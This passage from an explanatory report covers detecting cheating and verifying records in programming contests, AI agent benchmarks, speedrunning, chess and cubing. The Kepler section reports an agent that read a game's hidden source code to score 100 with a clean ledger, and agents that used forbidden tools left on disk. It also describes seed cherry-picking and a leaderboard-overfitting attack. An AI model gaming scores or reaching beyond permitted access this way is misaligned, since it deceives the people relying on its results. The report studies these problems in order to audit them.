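| AtCoder algorithm contests | Allowed with AtCoder's own prompt or a translation-only tool | Banned | Banned |
| AtCoder short heuristic contests | Allowed with AtCoder's own prompt | Allowed in three named products | Banned |

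AtCoder had previously welcomed AI in heuristic contests. Its *Introduction of Generative AI Rules in AHC* objected only to automatically generating large numbers of programs and selecting the best. By August 2026, according to AtCoder's *Generative AI Rule Changes for Short AHCs*, AI systems could develop ideas, write the code and improve it from the problem alone. AtCoder also worried that contestants could buy an advantage with more expensive AI plans.

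These rules are hard to enforce. AtCoder permits internet searches but asks contestants not to read the AI summaries in the results, and it can hardly know whether they comply. Contestants may not know what their tools are doing either. In July 2026, AtCoder promised in *Planned Changes to the Generative AI Rules for AHC* to specify whether an ordinary chat service may run its own loop of testing and improvement.

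AtCoder is considering a different solution, limiting contestants to an official AI service with a fixed allowance. It proposes this mainly to reduce the advantage of spending more, but the service could also give organisers a log of the help each contestant received. Contestants could still get round the restriction by using a second computer.

Codeforces relies on matching code. If two contestants submit the same code, and it wasn't public before the contest, Mirzayanov counts this as evidence of cheating. This method catches people who share a solution, but it can catch two people who paste answers from a chatbot only if those answers are similar enough. A contestant raised this problem under the announcement, and a reply conceded that an online contest can't enforce all its rules strictly. Um_nik, who coordinated a Codeforces round in 2025, wrote that honest contestants would have to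 accept some AI cheating.

*Same Same But Different* (2025) found that programs written by GPT-4 resembled one another more than human programs did, and suggested that teachers add AI solutions to the submissions they compare. But it also warned that plagiarism detectors aren't ideal for finding generated code. A similarity check can only flag a program if there is a similar one to compare it with, and a contestant can ask a model for another version or rewrite its answer.

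A programming course at Purdue University shows how much such a check can miss. In spring 2026, staff ran MOSS, a standard program for finding similar code, and it found only two or three suspicious pairs per assignment, or 26 to 39 pairs over 13 assignments. Staff also used Argus, a program that examines how each student's code developed. After reviewing its results, they flagged 267 of the 584 students who had completed the first exam (45.7%).

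*Argus* (Racovan, May and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the copies of a student's code that the university's server saves every time the student tests it. It looks for C features that the course hasn't taught and for sudden bursts of code, such as 30 or more new lines added at 15 or more lines a minute. Three staff members then spent about eight hours each reviewing the students with the highest Argus scores. Among the top 150, they found four with too little evidence to pursue, including students who had pasted text from the assignment itself.

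Two comparisons support the result. Average scores on Argus were 1.1 in 2020 and 0.5 in 2022, before most students had access to capable coding assistants, but 11.9 in 2026. Flagged students also averaged 61.9% in supervised exams, compared with 73.5% for the others. But neither comparison establishes how many of the 267 students were innocent, and weaker students may be more likely to use AI. A student who expects this kind of check could also type out a generated answer slowly.

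Most online contests have no such history to examine, so Pan and colleagues suggest comparing a contestant's online results with their performance at supervised events. The *Trackmania* investigators did something similar with Riolu's live and offline runs. Such a comparison can't prove that a model wrote a particular program, but it might show that a contestant's rating is implausible.

A similar gap has appeared in mathematics contests. In *What Does AI Do for Olympiad Students?*, Bradford (2026) reports that Canada dropped the Repêchage, a take-home test that could lead to a place on its olympiad team, because of concerns about cheating. For the first time, students had needed a perfect score to advance. Bradford, a high school student in New York, saw little change in results on supervised tests but gives no figures.

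The number of people Codeforces removes doesn't show how common AI cheating is either. After the Goodbye 2025 round, ink65536 (2026), in *Goodbye 2025*, saw their rank improve from 3141 to 3017 and concluded that 124 people above them had used AI. About 4% of the people ahead of them had disappeared, but the change in rank doesn't show why Codeforces removed those people. Some may have copied from one another.

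### Recomputing an agent's score from its log

AI agents usually work on a computer that can record each action, so a reviewer may be able to recompute the score from the log. Wu (2026) did this in *Kepler* for ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small games whose rules an agent has to discover by playing. The agent's score depends on how many actions it takes compared with human players. Wu's harness, also called Kepler, has the agent write a program that predicts how the game will behave, use it to plan, and then compare its predictions with what happens.

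Wu's audit looked for six ways in which an agent could corrupt its score:

- reading the game's source code or other hidden information
- writing its own score
- acting outside the permitted channel
- editing the log of actions
- changing the tools that score it
- looking the game up online

One script searches the saved records for signs of these. Another recounts the actions from an append-only ledger, a file to which the harness only adds entries, and checks that no level received credit for fewer actions than the ledger shows. All 50 runs in the published results passed the search. Of the 363 levels recounted, 354 matched exactly, nine had less favourable scores than the ledger would have allowed, and none had an inflated score. Wu published the ledgers and scripts, so others can repeat the calculation.

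The benchmark's server also replayed the recorded actions. For the final results, it confirmed average scores of 100.00 with Claude Opus 5 and 95.97 with GPT-5.6 Sol. An earlier set of runs had scored 100.00 on Wu's computer but only 94.42 on the server, because two runs each contained a click outside the playing area that the local version of the game accepted and the server rejected. Console verification guards against the same kind of error, in which a run depends on a flaw in its author's copy of the game.

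But a correct ledger doesn't show how an agent found its solution. In one earlier run, the agent explored the computer's files, read all 2,172 lines of the game's source code and scored a perfect 100. It used fewer actions than honest play, made no wrong predictions and had a clean ledger. Wu had already presented this run as leading evidence that Kepler worked. After the agent's access to the source became known, Wu withdrew the result and reran the game, and the score was 46.91.

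Wu also gave six agents the same games without Kepler's tools, to measure how much the tools helped. The tools were still elsewhere on the disk, and all six agents found and used them. Both groups therefore had the tools, which made the comparison useless, and a recount of the agents' actions would not have revealed the problem.

The search for forbidden access can find only what the agent's software recorded, and Wu moved the game files out of the agents' working folders but left them readable. The rules forbid agents to edit the ledger, but the computer doesn't prevent it. The ledger also can't show whether a model saw these public games during training. The agent makes the scored attempt after it has learned the game, so the ledger for that attempt leaves out much of the effort that led to it.

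A clean audit doesn't show that the harness worked as its author intended. Across five sets of results, Kepler's planning program crashed every time an agent called it. The agents wrote replacements and carried on, and the six checks flagged nothing, because nobody had falsified anything. Wu now tests each tool separately.

### When an exact replay is impossible

The server could replay Kepler's runs because it had a fixed list of actions and a game that responded to them in the same way. Repeating the agent's search for those actions is much harder. A language model normally samples each piece of text, meaning it chooses at random from several weighted options. One different choice can lead to a different action and change everything after it. The model's provider may also have updated it since the first run. If the agent used live websites, even its recorded actions may no longer work because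 the pages have changed.

These differences can be large. When Wu repeated one game with GPT-5.6 Sol and the same settings, the score went from 47.6 to 100. For programming contests, *When Elo Lies* (2026) found that chance, the order of submissions and the choice of contests could together shift a model's rating by more than 1,100 points. On Codeforces, a gain of that size would raise a "Specialist" rated 1,500 to "International Grandmaster", the second-highest of ten ranks.

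Organisers can still replay the recorded actions if the environment is deterministic, recompute the score from the log, and read the log for forbidden access. If an agent submits a program, they can run that program again without the agent. They can also run the agent several times and see whether the claimed score falls within the usual range. Averages over many games are more useful for this than single-game scores. Wu estimates that Kepler's average over 25 games varies by only one or two points between runs.

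A much lower score on a second attempt at a single game is weak evidence of cheating. The score of the agent that read the source code fell from 100 to 46.91 when Wu ran its game again, but scores from the honest runs with GPT-5.6 Sol differed by almost as much. Instead, the record of the agent opening the source file showed that the first score was invalid.

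## When do statistics settle whether a record is real?

Sometimes reviewers suspect a record only because the result looks too good to be luck, with no direct evidence such as a log entry or a missing frame. A calculation can settle whether the record is real if they know how often honest play would produce such a result and allow for all the other places where they might have found something just as strange. Contests also use probability to decide whether a small improvement on the old record is real or just luck.

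### Dream's luck

To finish *Minecraft*, a player needs up to 12 eyes of ender, each made from an ender pearl and blaze powder. Speedrunners get pearls by trading gold with creatures called piglins, which give pearls in 4.73% of trades (20 in 423). The powder comes from rods, which creatures called blazes drop 50% of the time when killed. Over six livestreams in October 2020, Dream, a YouTuber with 12 million subscribers, got pearls in 42 of 262 trades and rods from 211 of 305 blazes. A player with average luck would have got pearls in about 12 trades and rods from about 152 blazes.

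The Minecraft Speedrunning Team's *Dream Investigation Results* (2020) starts from the binomial formula, which gives the chance of at least k successes in n independent tries:

P(k or more) = sum, for i from k to n, of C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

Here p is the chance of success on each try, and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i tries succeed. The answer is a p-value, the chance of a result at least this extreme if the game was working normally. It comes to 1 in 177 billion for the pearls and 1 in 114 billion for the rods. Their product is about 1 in 20 sextillion.

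People had noticed these streams because they were lucky, so the moderators did not rely on that number. They imagined an investigator, Shifty Sam, who wants to frame Dream and can choose which data to show, and calculated how often Sam would succeed against an honest player.

Sam's first trick is to recalculate the p-value after every trade and stop when it looks worst. Suppose he watches coin flips and stops at any p-value below 5%. Five heads in the first five flips have a probability of 1/32, or about 3%, so he would stop there. The moderators' program adds that 1/32 to Sam's chance of success, removes those sequences to avoid counting them twice, and goes on to the sixth flip.

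Sam can also choose the streams. Dream had streamed this version of the game 11 times, which gives 66 sequences of consecutive streams (11 × 12 ÷ 2). Finally, Sam can choose the player, and the moderators assumed there were 1,000 runners to choose from. If each of m choices has a chance p of looking this suspicious, the chance that at least one does is at most 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ, or roughly m × p when p is tiny.

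| Correction, applied in order | Pearls | Rods |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 177 billion | 1 in 114 billion |
| Stopping at the worst moment | 1 in 82 billion | 1 in 21 billion |
| Choosing among 66 sequences of streams | 1 in 1.2 billion | Not needed |
| Choosing among 1,000 runners | 1 in 1.2 million | Not needed |

The rods did not need the last two corrections because investigators looked at them only after the pearls had drawn attention to these streams. The moderators then combined the two results by Fisher's method, which asks how often two independent p-values would have a product as small as this one. If the product is q, the answer is q × (1 − ln q), which here is about 1 in 680 trillion. Sam might also have tried other random events, so they allowed for ten kinds and multiplied by the 90 ordered pairs. The final figure was 1 in 7.5 trillion. (Dot Esports gave the result of the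 final analysis as 1 in 177 billion, which is the uncorrected figure for pearls alone.)

When the odds are this long, a mistake in the model is a bigger worry than coincidence. The moderators therefore read the game's code to check that their probabilities were right and that nothing reset the random numbers in a way that would favor the runner. Trades and rod drops use separate random number generators, so a single bug would be unlikely to affect both. Other leading runners had much more ordinary results.

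Dream objected that the sample began when his luck looked odd and ended when he reached a personal best. A statistician he hired argued in an anonymous reply that the odds were not extreme enough to rule out an unmodified game, and that the moderators should have allowed for 37 kinds of random event instead of ten. That change would multiply the probability by 1,332 instead of 90, giving odds of about 1 in 510 billion. The moderators rejected the number 37 but said it would not have changed their conclusion.

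The moderators removed the run, which had been in fifth place. On 30 May 2021 Dream admitted that he had used a disallowed modification during about six streams. According to Kotaku Australia, he said that a developer had built it for his videos and that he hadn't realised it was running. His admission confirmed the calculation's finding that the game was modified, but the calculation couldn't show whether he knew. His files couldn't have settled that afterwards either, because he could have changed them. According to PC Gamer's *Minecraft speedrunner Dream admits to accidentally cheating in record-setting run*, the moderators declined to examine the files he offered.

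### How chess measures suspicion

Investigators can get the exact chance of a pearl from *Minecraft*'s code, but in chess they have to use other people's games to estimate how likely a person is to find a good move. They compare players' moves with those of chess engines, programs that play far better than any human. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist, designed the only method that FIDE, the international chess federation, had approved when it last set its thresholds, in 2024.

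A player with a rating near 2100 chooses the same move as the engine Stockfish about half the time, according to Regan's *Prof. Regan's statistical system explained* (2025). From a rating of 1400 to one of 2800, close to the world's best, the expected share rises only from 39% to 61%. A z-score expresses how far a player's result lies from what the rating predicts:

z = (actual result − expected result) ÷ standard deviation

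The standard deviation measures the usual spread of results. Someone who flips 100 fair coins expects 50 heads with a standard deviation of 5, so 65 heads give a z-score of 3. An honest flipper gets that far above average about once in 750 attempts.

Regan's system has two stages. A quick screening uses broad averages to put every player on the coin-flip scale. The full test, which takes hours per game, estimates the probability of each move in the positions the player faced. Players often look suspicious in the screening because they had many positions with an obvious best move, and their scores fall to normal in the full test. In 2023 a player rated in the 1400s got a screening score of 75, equivalent to a z-score of 5, despite winning only four points from nine games. If screening scores followed the bell curve exactly, a score that high would turn up about once in 35 years among the roughly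 100,000 results Regan counts annually. The player may have cheated, but the screening averages may also fit some honest games badly, so Regan is right to keep the screening out of verdicts.

Under FIDE's *Fair Play Regulations* (2024), a z-score above 4.25 online or 5.00 over the board is enough on its own to create a presumption of cheating, which the player then has to rebut. Below those thresholds FIDE needs other evidence, such as video or the opinion of strong players, and can use a z-score of 2.50 or more to support it. A complaint based only on the assumption that someone played too well for their rating counts as manifestly unfounded.

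The threshold is higher over the board because cheating there is rarer. In his talk *Statistical Chess Cheating Detection*, Regan took a result that an honest player would produce about once in 30,000 tries. If one player in 10,000 cheats over the board, dividing 30,000 by 10,000 gives odds of about 3 to 1 that this player cheated. If one in 100 cheats online, the same result gives odds of about 300 to 1. He treats 100 to 1 as the bottom of the range that satisfies the Court of Arbitration for Sport. This calculation assumes that a cheat is almost certain to score so highly. If only half of cheats would, the odds are halved.

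Statistics need particular care when the results are chosen after the event. From 2023, the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik published statistics about players in online tournaments, relying mainly on winning streaks, accuracy scores and performance ratings. Strong players who play thousands of games against weaker opponents will have many long winning streaks, even though one streak can look damning by itself. A player who wins 90% of games, each independent of the last, has only a 1.5% chance of winning the next 40, but can expect about 15 streaks of 40 or more over 10,000 games.

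Experts consulted by FIDE's Fair Play Commission similarly found that Hikaru Nakamura's streaks were consistent with normal play, according to FIDE's *Case no. 12/2025* (2026). One of them, Smerdon, applied Kramnik's parameters to the top 50 blitz players on Chess.com and found nothing abnormal. The experts also considered accuracy scores and performance ratings unreliable as proof of cheating. Kramnik maintained that his evidence was sound and said he was willing to submit it for independent review. FIDE's ethics commission did not decide whether his method was valid, because he had not fully disclosed it.

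### How often is a flag right?

A test that rarely flags honest people can still be wrong about many of the people it flags. Suppose a million people enter a contest and one in 1,000 cheats. The test catches half of the cheats and wrongly flags one honest entrant in 10,000. It flags 500 of the 1,000 cheats and about 100 of the 999,000 honest entrants, so a flag is right about 83% of the time. In general:

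chance that a flag is right = b × s ÷ (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

where b is the share of entrants who cheat, s the share of cheats that the test catches, and f the share of honest entrants that it flags. With the same test, the answer changes considerably with b:

| Entrants who cheat | Cheats flagged, per million entrants | Honest entrants flagged | Chance that a flag is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 50 | 100 | 33% |
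| 1 in 1,000 | 500 | 100 | 83% |
| 1 in 50 | 10,000 | 98 | 99.0% |
| 1 in 10 | 50,000 | 90 | 99.8% |

If 83% of flagged people are cheats, about one in six is innocent. A flag may then justify asking for more evidence, but it would be a poor basis for a ban. On a board where one entrant in ten cheats, a flag is nearly conclusive, but a clean result is less reliable. The test misses 50,000 cheats, about one in 19 of the entrants it does not flag.

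All of this depends on the false-flag rate, which is hard to measure. If the true rate were one in 1,000 instead of one in 10,000, the 83% would drop to 33%. Few communities have 10,000 entrants they know to be honest, and even an organiser who tested that many and saw no flags couldn't rule out a rate of three in 10,000.

This problem doesn't affect the Dream case because the odds were so low. Even if only one runner in a million modified the game, odds of 1 in 7.5 trillion would still count overwhelmingly against him.

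### Models of human skill and AI agents

Regan's test checks whether a player's moves are plausible for a person with that rating. An AI agent has no human rating, and its developer may have built it to match an engine move for move. A high z-score would only confirm that the agent doesn't play like a human. A low one wouldn't clear it, because an agent could use forbidden help and still play like an average person. The tapping rates in the *Trackmania* investigation have the same limit.

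A reviewer could try to estimate the agent's skill from its earlier results, much as Regan uses a player's rating. But the developer can replace the underlying model overnight, and a sudden jump in performance would then be normal. Honest scores can also vary widely between attempts, even with the same model and settings, as Wu found.

The pearl calculation also applies to AI agents, because its probabilities come from the game's code and hold for any player. If an agent received 42 pearls in 262 trades in *Minecraft*, the same arithmetic would show that something had changed the game.

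### Parameter Golf's test for small gains

Training a language model involves chance too. The random seed determines the model's starting weights, among other things, so the same program gets slightly different scores with different seeds. A program that is no better than the current record holder might therefore beat the record by luck.

OpenAI's Parameter Golf contest scored models in bits per byte, the average number of bits a model needs to encode each byte of text it has not seen. Lower scores are better. A new record had to beat the old one by at least 0.005 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The contest's FAQ, *What exactly counts toward the 16MB artifact size?*, also required enough training logs to show this improvement with p below 0.01. Three runs were typically enough, according to Runpod's *OpenAI's Parameter Golf*.

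The more an entry's runs vary, the further past 0.005 it has to get. With a standard t-test, the average of three runs must exceed the threshold by about four times the standard deviation between runs. With ten runs, 0.9 times the standard deviation is enough. An entrant with a marginal improvement therefore has to pay for more training runs than one with a large improvement, who can stop after three.

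The rule limits the chance that a single entry passes by luck, but if there are enough entries, some probably will. Suppose 2,000 entries all have a true improvement of exactly 0.005 nats. Each has a 1% chance of passing, so about 20 would pass by luck. This is a worst case, since most entries won't sit at the threshold, and those 20 would still be somewhat better than the old record.

The margin would keep out almost all entries with no improvement, much more effectively than the p-value does. If single runs vary with a standard deviation of 0.002 nats (a figure assumed for illustration), the average of three runs would come out 0.005 nats better by chance less than once in 100,000 times.

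Both protections weaken if entrants choose which runs to report. An agent could train the same program with 30 seeds, which takes five hours on one of the contest's machines at ten minutes per run, and submit the best three logs. On average, those three would be about 1.7 standard deviations better than the program's true performance. They would also be close together because all three come from the same end of the range, so the t-test would underestimate how much the program's results vary. A program whose true performance is exactly at the threshold would then probably pass.

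OpenAI's *Parameter Golf* allows entrants to tune settings over many runs, but its answer about external computing singles out "brute-forcing seeds" as an exception. A reader can't tell from three submitted logs how many others the entrant threw away. A human might also try a few extra seeds, but an agent can keep trying them all night, and may treat this as ordinary tuning unless someone tells it not to.

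A significance test also assumes that the score measures what it should. Repeating a run doesn't check this, because runs with the same flaw will still agree. One entry in OpenAI's *Pull requests* (2026) claimed an average of 0.00000035 bits per byte over three seeds, while ordinary entries nearby claimed about 1.1 to 1.2. At that rate, a billion bytes of text would fit into 350 bits, which is normally enough for about 44 characters.

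### How repeated submissions reveal the test

In many machine-learning contests, the organiser scores entrants' answers to a test set and keeps the correct answers hidden. Each published score reveals a little about the correct answers, so after enough submissions an entrant can fit the test set without getting better at the task.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack that needs no knowledge of the task at all. Suppose every question has the answer yes or no:

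1. Submit many sets of random answers.
2. Keep the sets that score at least 50%.
3. For each question, submit the answer that most of the kept sets give.

A random set of answers that scores above 50% matches the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the majority vote adds up these advantages. With 4,000 questions, 400 random submissions would raise the score to about 57%, but the attacker would still get 50% on new questions. The false gain grows roughly in proportion to √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of test questions.

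Kaggle, which hosts such contests, limited how often people could submit and rounded the scores it displayed. Rounding to five decimal places does almost nothing to stop the attack, because the attacker only needs to know which sets scored above half.

Blum and Hardt's Ladder mechanism releases less information. If a submission lowers the entrant's best published error rate by more than a fixed margin, the Ladder publishes the new rate, rounded to a multiple of the margin. Otherwise it repeats the old one. Suppose the margin is 0.01 and the published rate is 0.20. A submission with an error rate of 0.195 leaves the board unchanged, and the entrant doesn't learn whether it was slightly better or much worse. A submission with an error rate of 0.187 changes the board to 0.19.

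The mechanism works because an error rate between 0 and 1 can't fall by 0.01 more than about 100 times. However many submissions an entrant makes, nearly all get the same uninformative reply. This limits how many different sequences of replies the entrant could have seen and reacted to, so Blum and Hardt can bound the chance that the test set gives a misleading score in any of them.

Their guarantee compares the published rate with the true error rate of the best submission so far, meaning the rate it would have on an endless supply of similar questions. With a suitable margin, the gap between them is, with high probability, never more than a constant times

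(log(kn) ÷ n)^(1/3)

This bound depends on the number of submissions (k) only through a logarithm, so with 4,000 questions, going from 1,000 submissions to a million raises it by about 13%. Under Kaggle's system, the same increase would multiply the √k factor in the attack's gain by more than thirty, although the gain would stop growing once the score reached its maximum.

But the guarantee is weak at ordinary sizes. With 4,000 questions and 1,000 submissions, Blum and Hardt's formula guarantees with 95% confidence only that the published rate is within about 22 percentage points of the true rate. To get within two points, an organiser would need nearly six million questions. In practice, the Ladder did much better than its guarantee. Blum and Hardt tested a version that sets its own margin against their attack, using 4,000 questions. It showed only a small bias, while Kaggle's system showed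 a large one. When they used the Ladder to rescore a real Kaggle contest with 1,785 usable submissions from 200 teams, the rankings barely changed.

The guarantee puts no limit on how clever entrants are or how often they submit, but it does make other assumptions:

- The test questions are independent draws from the same source as the questions that matter.
- The error on any one question is bounded, so that one answer can't swamp the average.
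- Entrants learn about the hidden answers only from the leaderboard.
- Each team has one account, if the organiser runs a separate Ladder for each team.

A leaked answer key breaks the third assumption, and agents could easily break the fourth. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of test questions needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts one entrant holds, so an entrant with 100 accounts would require about 100 times as many questions. Blum and Hardt suggest instead running one Ladder for each position on the leaderboard, an approach that does not depend on who owns which account.

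The Ladder relies on withholding scores, which works only if nobody but the organiser can calculate them. It would not have helped Parameter Golf, because entrants could measure their validation scores themselves.

### Private test sets and fresh reruns

Kaggle also splits its hidden answers in two. One part produces the public leaderboard during the contest, and the other produces the final ranking after it closes. In the contest that Blum and Hardt studied, the public part had 3,600 items and the private part 8,400. Entrants can overfit the public part, but they get no feedback from the private part until the contest is over.

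This method suits a contest with a closing date. A leaderboard that stays open for years needs a new private set for each round of final scores, because entrants start learning from the old set as soon as its results are published. Between rounds of final scores, the public ranking remains as easy to distort as before.

Even on a private set, the top score among many entrants can be partly luck. If 1,000 equally good programs each had a true accuracy of 80% and made independent mistakes, the best of them would score about 81.4% on 8,400 questions. Real entries often make the same mistakes, which reduces this effect but doesn't eliminate it. Blum and Hardt compared the top public entry with the next nine on the private data. After they corrected for making nine comparisons, only the entries in eighth and ninth place differed significantly from the top one.

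When the organiser retrains the submitted code with new seeds, the submitter loses the advantage of choosing the best three of 30 runs, though scores still vary by chance. The organiser has to pick the seeds, because a seed that produced a good score is likely to do so again. When OpenAI reran the entries on its record leaderboard, it also checked that each had beaten the record at the time of submission. Three full runs of training and evaluation take up to an hour on one machine, so rerunning the contest's 47 accepted records would take about two days.

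The organiser needs the entrant's code to rerun an entry, but can use a private test set with the entrant's answers alone. Rerunning with new seeds shows whether the score depended on a lucky seed, but a program tuned to the old test text keeps its advantage on that text however many seeds the organiser tries. To remove both kinds of luck, the organiser has to use new seeds and text that entrants have never been able to score themselves against.

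## Who decides, and how are accusations and appeals handled?

When a replay fails or a p-value looks suspicious, someone still has to weigh the evidence and decide whether to remove the entry. That person is often an unpaid volunteer who plays the same game as the accused.

### Four ways to organise review

Speed Demos Archive has two verification systems. In private verification, people who know the game discuss the run in a closed message thread. Public verification is open to anyone on the forum, even people who haven't played the game. The site asks these volunteers to judge what they can, such as whether the runner hesitates, and to say what they can't check. They also decide whether a run is good enough to publish. The site may turn down a world record in a game that few people have tried to optimise, yet accept a slower run in a very competitive one. If verifiers had similar priorities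 in 2009, that may help explain why they passed the *Diablo* run.

Speedrun.com leaves rulings to each game's moderators. Its *Moderation Rules* set the standard of proof at whatever the game's community expects, rejecting both "innocent until proven guilty" and the reverse. The same video could therefore pass on one leaderboard and fail on another. Site staff can replace moderators who no longer represent the runners, but they don't want to do so every time opinion shifts, and a 51–49 vote may not persuade them. They rarely intervene in disputes within a game, so a player with one rejected run probably has little chance of getting them to overturn the decision.

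A TASVideos judge can use a replay to settle whether a run works, so the site's general rules deal mostly with people's conduct. Each person may have only one account, and the site indefinitely bans anyone who opens a second one to evade a ban. A temporary ban delays the author's pending submissions, but an indefinite ban cancels them. The author can resubmit if the site lifts the ban.

The World Cube Association (WCA), which governs competitions in solving Rubik's Cube and similar puzzles, has the most formal system of the four. Officials called delegates rule on incidents at each competition, and a volunteer Integrity Committee investigates serious or disputed cases. The Disciplinary Committee did this until August 2024, when the WCA merged it with another body to form the Integrity Committee, as Behzaad (2024) announced in *Amendments to the Motions Approved (September 2024)*. Under the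 WCA's *Suspensions and other Sanctions* (2025), the committee must tell people the grounds for a suspension and let them respond before it suspends them. Anyone suspended can ask a separate Appeals Committee for reinstatement. As the WCA's *Integrity Committee* (2025) sets out, people normally can't sit on both committees, and the Appeals Committee takes any case that the Integrity Committee can't investigate without bias.

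| Body | Who reviews | Is review public? | Grounds for rejection | Sanctions | Can a ruling change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed Demos Archive | Volunteer verifiers | Only in public verification | Weak play, a poor recording or signs of cheating | Rejection or removal | The site offered to restore Groobo's runs if he produced evidence |
| Speedrun.com | Each game's moderators | No general requirement | The community wants more proof | Rejection, or loss of the account | Staff can replace the moderators |
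| TASVideos | A "judge", with comments from others | Users discuss runs on the forum | The file fails to replay or breaks a rule | Rejection or a ban | Authors can resubmit after a ban ends |
| WCA | Delegates, then the Integrity Committee | Afterwards, in digests and some full reports | Evidence of cheating | Warnings, voided results and bans | Competitors can go to the Appeals Committee |

### A well-known cuber's results

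In 2023 the WCA's Disciplinary Committee concluded that a well-known competitor had cheated in multiple events over two years. Longbehn's *WDC Report on a Case of Cheating* announced a two-and-a-half-year ban ending on 24 June 2026. The competitor could submit footage of past solves, and the committee disqualified every result that it couldn't confirm as valid. It also disqualified the results from any later round that the competitor had reached only because of a disqualified result.

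The World Cube Association's *WDC Digest 2023-Q4*, which appears to describe the same case, says the committee voided all of the competitor's results because it could not trust the competitor's account of when the cheating began. The committee offered to restore results that had enough supporting video.

The committee first had to establish that the competitor had cheated. The burden of proof then moved to the competitor, who had to show which results were honest. This seems fair, because the competitor knew what had happened at each competition and the committee didn't. But an honest result that nobody filmed would be removed along with the false ones.

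The committee does not shift the burden of proof to the accused on suspicion alone. The World Cube Association's *WIC Digest 2024-Q3* reports two cases of suspected peeking under a blindfold that the committee closed without enough evidence to prove or disprove cheating. The four most recent quarterly digests in Miller's *Disciplinary Log* list 57 closed cases, which ended in 18 bans, 19 warnings and 20 decisions to take no action. Some of these cases concerned theft or harassment, so the figures don't show how often accusations of cheating succeed.

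The WCA published its report on the well-known competitor because that person still held a record. It withheld the name because of the competitor's age and asked the community not to reveal it. It had also asked people not to discuss such cases during an investigation, because a suspect who learns that a YouTube video contains proof can delete it before the committee makes a copy.

### Billy Mitchell's Donkey Kong scores

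Twin Galaxies, which has tracked arcade-game records since the 1980s, by contrast let its members examine a disputed score in public. Its best-known case concerned Billy Mitchell, who had set *Donkey Kong* world records of 1,047,200 points in 2005, 1,050,200 in 2007 and 1,062,800 in 2010. The rules required an original, unmodified arcade machine. In August 2017 a member, Jeremy Young, argued that the recordings came from MAME, software that runs arcade games on an ordinary computer, where a player can use cheating tools that the arcade machine doesn't have.

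Young's evidence was how the game draws a new level. On the original circuit board, the first frame shows parts of five girders. Under emulation, it shows three girders, one with a small protruding line that players call the "girder finger". Screenshots from Mitchell's recordings showed three girders and the finger. According to *Mitchell v Jobst* (2025), the District Court of Queensland's judgment in a later defamation case, Twin Galaxies reported that two outside investigations agreed with its own. Mitchell had engaged one of those investigators to examine the case on his behalf.

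On 12 April 2018 Twin Galaxies ruled that an unmodified machine had not produced the 2005 and 2007 tapes. It could not say for certain that MAME had, and it did not have enough evidence to rule on the 2010 score. Even so, it banned Mitchell and removed all of his scores. These included scores that Young had not challenged, such as a perfect game of *Pac-Man* from 1999, so the penalty went well beyond the findings. Guinness World Records removed Mitchell's records the next day because Twin Galaxies was its source for them.

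In June 2020 Guinness reversed its position, citing "compelling new evidence" that included eyewitness and expert testimony, but it gave no details (Guinness World Records, 2020). Its editor-in-chief said in a video that Guinness typically defers to the original decision when there is debate. This default keeps an old record in place unless the case against it is strong, whereas Twin Galaxies removed scores once the tapes could no longer support them.

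Legal pressure may also explain the reversal. ersatz_cats, a blogger openly hostile to Mitchell, published letters between Mitchell's lawyers and Guinness's that had come out during Mitchell's lawsuit against Twin Galaxies. Guinness first offered to restore only the *Pac-Man* records, then added the *Donkey Kong* scores over the next three months, on condition that Mitchell gave up his legal claims. Its lawyer's last letter still called them "bogus, threatened claims". According to ersatz_cats, the lawyers discussed case law in the letters but never the girders. Guinness staff could still have studied Mitchell's evidence separately, but given the letters, the reversal is a poor reason to believe the scores.

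Mitchell sued Twin Galaxies for defamation in April 2019. His expert thought a malfunctioning original machine could have made the images on the tapes. The two sides settled in January 2024. Twin Galaxies put his scores in a historical database and took the dispute thread off public display, so outsiders lost easy access to the discussion behind the ruling. Time Extension (2024) reported that the ban remained and that neither the live leaderboards nor Twin Galaxies' opinion of the scores had changed.

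In April 2025 the Queensland court awarded Mitchell A$350,000 in damages, plus interest, against the YouTuber Karl Jobst. The case was about Jobst's claims linking Mitchell to another YouTuber's suicide, and the judge said he did not need to decide whether Mitchell had cheated. Mitchell testified that he has since beaten all three scores more than 20 times on livestreams. Those livestreams would show that he can reach such scores, but not how he made the old tapes.

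The judgment also gives review bodies reason to word their rulings carefully. Twin Galaxies never expressly called Mitchell a cheat, but the judge found that any reasonable reader would take its ruling to mean that he was one. People who bring challenges face legal risks too. Mitchell filed a complaint against Young in Florida in 2020, though he never served it.

### Weak points and remedies

Volunteers have limited time to review submissions. Speedrun.com generally gives moderators 21 days to process a submission, recommends at least three active moderators per leaderboard, and can appoint more if the existing ones fall behind. In *Regarding the Board Verifiers*, one game's verifiers reminded players that verifiers were unpaid and might overlook a glitch or mistime a run. They try to reduce mistakes by consulting one another in a private channel, but give no figures on how well this works.

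The WCA reports that members of its Integrity Committee work three to six hours a week on average. *Call for Applicants* (Hayles, 2025) asked candidates for leader to commit at least eight hours a week for two years, and only one person applied. Over nine quarters from mid-2024, the committee and its predecessor opened 140 cases and closed 125, so they nearly kept up with new cases. A later call for ordinary members brought in eight people, though four others left.

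Reviewers may also be friends with the people they review. The Queensland judge wrote that Walter Day, who founded Twin Galaxies, had clearly become a good friend of Mitchell's. Their friendship gives outsiders a reason to doubt approvals from Day's time, though it doesn't prove favouritism. Speedrun.com forbids favours such as moving a friend's run up the queue, and can remove moderators who grant them. The WCA's separate Appeals Committee is probably a stronger safeguard, because different people hear the appeal. Neither set of rules comes with evidence of how often it changes a decision.

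Expertise is also scarce. Mitchell's 2005 tape stood for 12 years before Young challenged it, and a casual viewer would not have known to look at the girders. Opening the dispute to all members helped because many people contributed, in a thread that grew to 326 pages. But this worked only because Twin Galaxies still had recordings to examine. It could not rule on the 2010 score, for which the original tape had gone missing. Organisers who want outside help should therefore save copies of the evidence before they announce an investigation, which would also address the WCA's concern about deleted videos.

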